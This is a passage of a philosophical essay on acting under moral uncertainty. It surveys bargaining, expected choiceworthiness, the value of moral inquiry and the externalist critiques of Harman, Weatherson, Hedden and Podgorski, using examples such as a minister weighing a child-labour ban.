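Kaczmarek and colleagues' first example is Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between deworming pills for children abroad and soup kitchens near her home. Suppose she is 60% sure of a view on which a dollar does five times as much good if it goes to deworming, and 40% sure of one on which it does five times as much if it goes to soup kitchens. If the two views' units are comparable, and a dollar to the less effective cause counts as 1 on each view, giving $100 to deworming has an expected choiceworthiness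 of 340, while splitting it 60–40 has 308. Kaczmarek and colleagues still think she should split the money, and that many people share this intuition. They describe moral doubt as a search for a fair compromise rather than the best gamble. That seems reasonable if the two views can't be compared, but if they can, Jane needs a reason to give up the extra 32.

Sometimes simply splitting the money would be a waste. In another example, Jane is equally divided between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is bad to bring anyone into existence. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. But malaria nets have some value on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues write the value of her donations as follows, where f, c and m are the shares that go to fertility, contraception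 and malaria nets:

- on total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- on anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If the representatives can't agree, the money is split between fertility and contraception, which gives 0 on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues then use a solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, which is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If all the money goes to malaria nets, each side gains 3, and the product of 9 is the highest available. If anti-natalism's scores were ten times as large, every product would also be ten times as large, and malaria nets would still come first. An extreme view therefore can't gain more influence over the bargain just by having very high stakes.

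But this also means that bargaining gives no extra weight to high stakes when they are real. If someone gives Singer's view and Dudeism equal credence, each view's representative starts with half her money, however much good that money could do in a famine. Trading can help, because a representative can give up something that matters little on his view to get something that matters a lot. But trading requires several things to trade, so the result depends on which decisions the representatives settle together. A minister who bargains over child labour alone may choose a different policy on it from one who bargains over her whole programme for government. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard this dependence as the main challenge for bargaining approaches.

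### What would you want if the view were true?

Makins thinks the expected choiceworthiness rule has problems because it takes its numbers from moral theories. He suggests that the minister instead ask how much she would want each policy if a given view were true. She then multiplies the strength of these desires by her credences, as before.

This lets her take account of moral views that have no numbers. The Ten Commandments forbid lying, for example, but don't give it a score. Someone wondering whether to tell a friend that he sings badly can still ask how much she would want to be honest, supposing that lying is always wrong. She also doesn't have to decide how much welfare a right is worth, because she compares only her own desires. The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that people can compare what they want under one supposition with what they want under another. Makins replies that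 they do it all the time, as when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny and doesn't want to if it rains.

On this approach, an extreme view has a large effect only if the person would care a lot about it if it were true. The minister might find that she would want the ban only slightly more than she does now if the strongest version of the rights view were true.

Makins accepts that instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people pursue their aims, doesn't require them to care about morality to any particular degree. Farooq, who hired children because they were easy to control, might still want cheap labour even supposing that hiring them seriously wronged them. It could then be rational for him to go on hiring them, although Makins would allow that he deserves moral criticism. Makins's proposal therefore answers a different question from the minister's, which was what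 a conscientious person should do when unsure what is right. If the minister asks how much one ought to care about each view, supposing it is true, the problem of comparing moral views returns.

### Can confidence in a moral view depend on the choice?

The rules so far assume that a person's credence in a moral view is the same whichever option she is considering. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, study what happens if it isn't. Their example is a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of scarce insulin in another. Its designers gave it two moral theories. On act utilitarianism, it should work out which choice does the most good. On two-level utilitarianism, it should follow a rule where one applies, such as "save lives wherever possible", and work out the consequences only where none does.

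| | Act utilitarianism | Two-level utilitarianism | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for saving the insulin | 1 | 4 | |
| Credence when judging the insulin | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Score for saving the patient | 0 | 3 | |
| Credence when judging the patient | 0.13 | 0.87 | 2.61 |

Saving the insulin is better on both theories, yet saving the patient gets the higher weighted score. This is because the robot has little computing power, which makes its calculations unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of any judgement that depends on them by 0.1. Both theories require calculations to judge saving the insulin, so their relative weights stay the same. To judge saving the patient, two-level utilitarianism requires only the rule and keeps its full weight of 0.40, while the weight of act utilitarianism falls from 0.60 to 0.06. After rescaling to add up to 1, the weights are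 0.87 for two-level utilitarianism and 0.13 for act utilitarianism.

The result violates the weak Pareto principle, which says that if one option is better on every view, it should be better overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that a wide class of rules can violate this principle, and they don't consider that a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within separate groups can disappear or reverse in the combined data. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a higher share of men than of women overall, although women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

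It seems better to treat the robot's poor calculations as factual uncertainty. If the robot can't predict whether the blockade will last, that is a reason to lower the insulin's expected value on both theories, since the insulin might not save many lives. It isn't a reason to think act utilitarianism less likely to be true when considering one door than the other. An adviser who rejected a policy that was better on every moral view she took seriously would struggle to explain why.

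### Doubt about a verdict without doubt about a theory

Few people assign a credence to each of several moral theories. Theisen found that ordinary moral doubt is mainly about conflicts between values. Someone with no opinion about utilitarianism can be unsure about a ban because she doesn't know how to weigh schooling against hunger. MacAskill and colleagues partly allow for this, since their "theories" can be single considerations, such as whether killing is as bad as letting someone die.

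Models of whole theories also suggest that people should work out their verdicts from their theories. But people are often surer of their verdicts, and confidence in a verdict also limits credence in theories. If the minister is 99.9% sure that it is wrong to beat a child for working slowly, she can have a total credence of at most 0.1% in the theories that permit it.

Jennifer Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) offers a version of the expected choiceworthiness rule that, as Baker describes it, doesn't depend on comparing theories. Instead, a person might be directly unsure how good or bad each option is. This fits the minister's experience better, but she still has to choose her units carefully.

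Suppose a ban would give each child an extra year of school but leave the family with three months of short meals. The minister is sure that both matter but unsure how much schooling makes up for how much hunger. Her credence is 0.3 that a year of school makes up for one month of short meals, 0.5 that it makes up for four months, and 0.2 that it makes up for eight. Weighted by her credences, a year of school makes up for 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.9 months of short meals. This is more than the three months the ban would cause, so the ban looks worthwhile.

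But she could also measure everything in years of school. A month of short meals is as bad as losing a year, a quarter of a year or an eighth of a year of school, depending on which moral view is right. Three months are therefore as bad, on average, as losing 3 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125) = 1.35 years of school. This is more than the one year that the child gains, so the ban looks like a mistake.

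Her credences are the same in both calculations. In the first, she assumed that she knew how bad a hungry month is and was unsure only about the value of school. In the second, she assumed the reverse. To choose between them, she has to say what she is unsure about. Someone who has gone hungry may know how bad it is and wonder only what school is worth. But a person who can't say which she is unsure about has the same problem as someone comparing a rights view with a welfare view, even though she has never thought about either theory.

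### What is it worth to find out more about morality?

If the minister accepts the scores in her original table, she can calculate the value of learning which moral view is right. Once she knew, she would choose the best policy on that view, which scores 10 in every case. Paying families has an expected choiceworthiness of 8.15, so the answer would be worth 10 − 8.15 = 1.85. Nobody can give her the answer for certain, so any real investigation is worth less.

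An argument is useful for this decision only if it might change what she does. Suppose it changes her credence in the welfare view but not the ratio of her credences in the other two. She should choose the ban if her credence in the welfare view falls below about 0.21, leave child labour alone if it rises above about 0.95, and pay families if it stays in between. A book that could only lower it from 0.40 to 0.30 would teach her something about ethics but wouldn't help her choose between these policies. If a year of further thought would leave children worse off by more than 1.85 on the same scale, she should start paying families now.

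The value of inquiry also depends on the exchange rate between the views' scores. If she multiplies the rights view's scores by five, her expected score is 24 if she learns which view is right before choosing, and at most 20 if she doesn't. Learning the answer is then worth 4 instead of 1.85. On a bargaining model, she can calculate the value of investigating on each view separately, but there may be no single figure to compare with what she would lose by waiting.

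According to Good's theorem, free information can't lower the expected value of a choice, but this guarantee doesn't extend to someone who follows her favourite moral theory. In Gustafsson's example, the minister chose the bold policy every time after reading the new argument, though on both views she would have done better to settle on the compromise in advance and never read the argument. People who refuse to compare moral views may therefore have reason to avoid moral arguments, which is an awkward result for a rule meant to guide conscientious people.

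Baker points out that accepting fanaticism would make research into moral theories with enormous stakes a top priority, and that this research would soon move from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism in search of ever larger infinities. The minister might then spend her time in office comparing accounts of hell instead of acting on child labour.

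## Should a person's own moral doubt affect what they ought to do?

Every rule for acting on moral doubt starts from how sure the minister is of each moral view. Externalists about moral uncertainty disagree with this approach. They think what she ought to do depends on which moral principles are true and on what she believes about the facts, but not on how sure she is of the principles. They can agree that Jill should give her patient the safe drug, because Jill doesn't know which of the other two would kill him. But if Jill also began to doubt that killing patients was wrong, they would say this doubt made no difference to what she ought to do.

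Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two people. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for a bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and is almost sure that eating meat is permissible, and Weatherson asks us to suppose that she is right. Carla clearly shouldn't use the bottle, but Weatherson thinks Martha would do nothing wrong by eating the steak. On this view, she shouldn't eat it if eating meat really were wrong, but the mere chance that it is wrong gives her no reason to choose the tofu. Someone who favours moral caution will say that Martha shouldn't eat the steak either, since she would be risking a serious wrong when she has a safe alternative.

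Van de Poel (2025) notes in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that people who write about when we may impose risks on others have neglected moral uncertainty. This neglect does no harm if externalists are right that a person's own moral doubt doesn't affect what they ought to do.

### Does a sincere moral mistake excuse a wrong?

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, bases her case for externalism on blame:

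1. If what a person ought to do depended on her moral beliefs, someone who was certain of a false moral view would be doing what she ought to do when she acted on it.
2. Nobody is to blame for doing what she ought to do, given what she believes.
3. People who do terrible things while certain that they are right are still to blame.
4. So what a person ought to do does not depend on her moral beliefs.

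Harman supports the second premise with two cases. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. She isn't to blame, because she didn't know she was poisoning him. Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's money. Harman thinks that knowing he is killing innocent people is enough to make Max blameworthy.

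Harman blames Max because he doesn't care enough about innocent people, and she thinks his false belief is itself a way of not caring. She rejects the suggestion that he must have thought carelessly about morality and is to blame for that, because ethics is hard and plenty of people think carefully and still get it wrong.

Harman's argument also applies to people who are only partly convinced. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, he is 10% sure that teaching a woman to drive is a grave moral wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, breaking his promise maximises expected choiceworthiness. She thinks Sue would be right to resent this, even if Sue knew he was only being careful.

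The third premise is convincing for murder but less so for smaller wrongs. In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), Hedden, also an externalist, observes that vegetarians don't usually resent their friends much for eating meat. He adds that this may be only because people seldom hold others to a higher standard than themselves.

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, gives two answers to Harman. One is that Bob should go by how probable the speaker's view is, which may differ from how confident Bob is in it. Someone who says "There's a 10% chance of rain" expresses her own confidence, but she is talking about the rain and can be wrong. Sepielli thinks the probability that women have a "proper role" that rules out driving is about zero, so he can say that Bob ought to keep his promise. This gives observers the right verdict on Bob, but it doesn't help Bob,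 who would say that there is a 10% chance that the speaker is right.

Sepielli's other answer is that an "ought" can matter even if obeying it doesn't excuse anyone. A person who wants to act well but isn't sure what morality requires can only try her best, and she needs to know what would count as her best try. She can't work that out from the instruction "Do whatever the true morality requires." This answer seems better because Sepielli can then agree with Harman that Max is to blame, though he has to reject Harman's second premise, at least for this kind of "ought".

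### Is it wrong to care about doing right?

Weatherson's main objection to moral caution concerns motives:

1. Someone who avoids an act only because it might turn out to be wrong is moved by a concern with rightness itself.
2. This is a bad motive, because good people care about such things as honesty, fairness and their friends' welfare, and not about rightness as such.
3. Morality doesn't require people to act from a bad motive.
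4. So morality doesn't require people to avoid acts just because they might be wrong.

The philosopher Michael Smith called this concern with rightness a "fetish" in 1994. Externalists often illustrate the idea with Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Huck seems admirable because he responds to Jim and ignores his own moral opinions.

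Weatherson also argues that the simplest principle of moral caution undermines itself. Suppose Martha accepts that it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when she has an alternative that is definitely permissible. She is almost sure that eating steak is permissible, and certain that eating tofu is. Her principle implies that eating steak is wrong, so she can't remain almost sure that it's permissible. Nobody who accepted the principle could have only a small doubt about eating meat, which is absurd. Defenders of caution can avoid this by saying that eating the steak would be irrational rather than wrong, but Weatherson doesn't find that a plausible criticism of Martha.

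MacAskill and colleagues defend concern with doing right. They ask what it would be rational for a morally conscientious person to choose, meaning someone who cares about doing right and avoiding wrong. There seems to be something good about a person who does what she believes is right, even if her belief is false. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, also disputes Weatherson's argument. If people's moral beliefs made no difference to how they should act, it would be hard to see why anyone should think about morality before deciding.

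Hedden accepts part of this. He thinks a good person can want to think harder about a moral question, particularly if it is about fairness or respect. He objects to hedging, which means choosing an act to reduce the expected amount of wrongdoing. But the two are hard to separate. Someone who wonders whether a policy is cruel, and holds back because it might be, is worried about the people it would hurt. The objection works best against someone who knows that an act might be wrong but has no idea why, and few people are in that position.

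### Can any rule weigh one moral view against another?

Hedden's own argument is about whether a rule for acting on moral doubt could work:

1. To take account of how much is at stake, a rule has to compare the stakes on one moral view with the stakes on another.
2. The views themselves don't settle these comparisons, and any comparison we add is either arbitrary or assumes the answers that the rule was supposed to give.
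3. So no such rule can tell people in general how to act on their moral doubts.

It is difficult to find an exchange rate between moral views, and some views don't fit on a numerical scale at all. Many people think that giving $1,000 to charity is admirable but optional. On this view, a person may give the money online, send it by post, or keep it. But if she gives it, she ought to do so online, because the money will arrive sooner at no extra cost. If we score these options, giving online must score the same as keeping the money, since neither is required over the other. Sending it by post must also score the same as keeping it, for the same reason. Giving online and sending by post would then have equal scores, even though giving online is better.

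Scoring giving and keeping the money equally would cause a further problem. Suppose someone is almost certain that giving is optional but has a tiny credence that keeping the money is slightly better. The view she is almost certain of scores the two options equally, so her tiny credence in the other view would determine that she ought to keep the money.

Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* gives a more hopeful example. A student who learns about factory farming begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to people. She thinks that factory farming might be terrible, rather than that cruelty to people might not be so bad. Her doubt already includes a comparison, because she holds the badness of cruelty to people fixed. Sepielli accepts that in many other cases such a comparison is impossible or too rough to use.

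Hedden's argument is therefore strong against a single formula for every kind of moral doubt, but weaker as support for externalism. He admits that there could be facts about how people should act on their doubts even if no formula captures those facts, and that he has no compelling argument against this. He doubts that we need such facts, partly because he suspects that anyone could in principle discover the basic moral truths by reasoning. But a minister who has to decide by Friday may not have time to do so.

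### A choice that is certain to be worse

Podgorski argues in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (2020) that ignoring moral beliefs can lead to a bad choice even when the person faces no moral dilemma. In one example, an angel who knows what is good and never lies brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She should obviously open the box.

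Heloise then hears a squeal from inside, so the box must contain either an azzip or a buzzip, two invented animals. She is evenly divided between two moral theories. On theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On theory B, the values are swapped. Since she trusts the angel, she can work out what each theory implies about the box. The table also shows what she would conclude if an equally honest and well-informed devil had told her that opening its box would be very bad.

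| | If theory A is true | If theory B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Her credence in the theory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Animal in the angel's box | azzip | buzzip |
| Value of opening the angel's box | +1 | +1 |
| Animal in the devil's box | buzzip | azzip |
| Value of opening the devil's box | −2 | −2 |

Suppose theory A is true. An externalist who maximises expected value will use theory A's values and Heloise's beliefs about the contents, which give each animal a probability of 0.5. Opening the angel's box is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and leaving it closed is worth 0. So the externalist would tell her to leave it closed, although she knows that opening it is better whichever theory is true. She has the same beliefs about the contents of the devil's box, so no rule that considers only those beliefs can recommend opening one box and not the other.

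The usual way of calculating expected choiceworthiness gives the same bad advice, because it also treats the contents of the box as independent of which theory is true. Podgorski can easily repair it by having Heloise calculate an option's worth on each theory using the probabilities she would assign if that theory were true. The angel's box then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the devil's scores −2.

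Externalists could try a similar repair by using the probabilities Heloise would assign if she assumed the true moral theory. This works for the boxes but fails in other cases. Podgorski imagines that Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable, while his friend Tom believes, correctly in this example, that only pleasure and suffering matter. Tom wants to steal a book that they both believe contains all the moral truths. Huck knows that Tom will be pleased if the book agrees with him and will go on a rampage if it doesn't. Huck expects the book to disagree with Tom, so he thinks the theft would be wrong and would lead to a rampage. But if he assumed Tom's theory, he would expect the book to please Tom, so the repair implies that Huck ought to steal it. It is hard to see how a sensible person in Huck's position could be moved to do that.

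An externalist could also say that no rational person would be unsure of the true theory, but this is a lot to ask of people whose moral intuitions mislead them. Or she could accept the odd verdict that Heloise should consider the animals and not the angel's promise. *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2021) argues that externalists can escape even stronger versions of the problem. Cases like Heloise's are also rare, though some don't involve angels. If you trust a wise friend to spend her Saturdays on the worthiest cause, your guess about where she is will depend on which cause you think is worthiest.

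### The official who enforces a cruel custom

Suppose local custom requires a district official to flog apprentice children who run away from their masters. He gains nothing from it, and he knows how much it hurts. He has listened to the children and considered the arguments against the custom, but he is still certain that enforcing it is his duty.

Anyone who thinks he should act on his own moral credences must accept that, in one sense, he ought to flog the child. What he ought to do also depends oddly on how sure he is. Suppose flogging is worth 1 if it is his duty and −100 if it is a grave wrong, and sparing the child is worth 0. If he is 90% sure it is his duty, flogging has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1, so he ought to spare the child. If he is more than about 99% sure, he ought to flog the child. So if careful thought removed his last doubts, he would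 become obliged to do it, even though the child would suffer just as much.

Externalists avoid this result. They say the official ought to spare the child, because flogging is cruel and he knows what it does. They must accept that if he spared the child out of pity, while believing he was neglecting his duty, he would be doing what he ought to do. Huck Finn's case makes that fairly easy to accept. It is harder to accept Harman's view that the official deserves blame however carefully he has thought. If ethics is as hard as she says, most conscientious people are probably to blame for something they sincerely believe is right. An externalist could avoid this by holding that the official acts wrongly but has an excuse, but would then have to give up Harman's argument.

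Externalism is also less helpful to the minister than to the official. The official can see what is wrong with flogging by looking at the child, but the minister already cares about both schooling and hunger, and more compassion won't help her weigh one against the other. An externalist can only say that she should use the correct weighting, which she doesn't know. She could also doubt any rule for acting on moral doubt, but Sepielli points out that people can equally doubt the rules for acting on factual uncertainty, and externalists accept those rules.

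### One "ought" or several?

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. In Sepielli's terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, "debaters" think "ought" has a single meaning that philosophers have to get right, while "dividers" think it has several legitimate ones. A divider can say that in one sense the official ought to spare the child, given what flogging is, and in another he ought to flog him, given what he believes about morality.

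Harman rejects this truce. She thinks both sides are asking what a person should do given everything they believe, and that the person's moral beliefs usually don't affect the answer. She compares this person to Mary, who relies on a bad method of reasoning because she thinks it is good. Mary shouldn't believe the conclusions she reaches with this method, even though she trusts it. Harman grants that we can ask what Mary should believe according to her method, but thinks the answer is uninteresting.

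Harman seems to be right about a person who is certain and wrong. Telling the official that he ought to flog the child, given his beliefs, only repeats his mistake to him. The question is much more interesting when someone knows she is unsure. The minister can't set her doubts aside and consult the true morality, and some ways of dealing with those doubts are better than others, as Heloise's choice shows. So what the minister ought to do, given her doubts, is worth studying, even if it can never excuse her.

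Both sides can also say that she should keep thinking when she has time. Hedden points out that the true morality, whatever it is, will often require people to think more about what is right, because those who do are more likely to act well.
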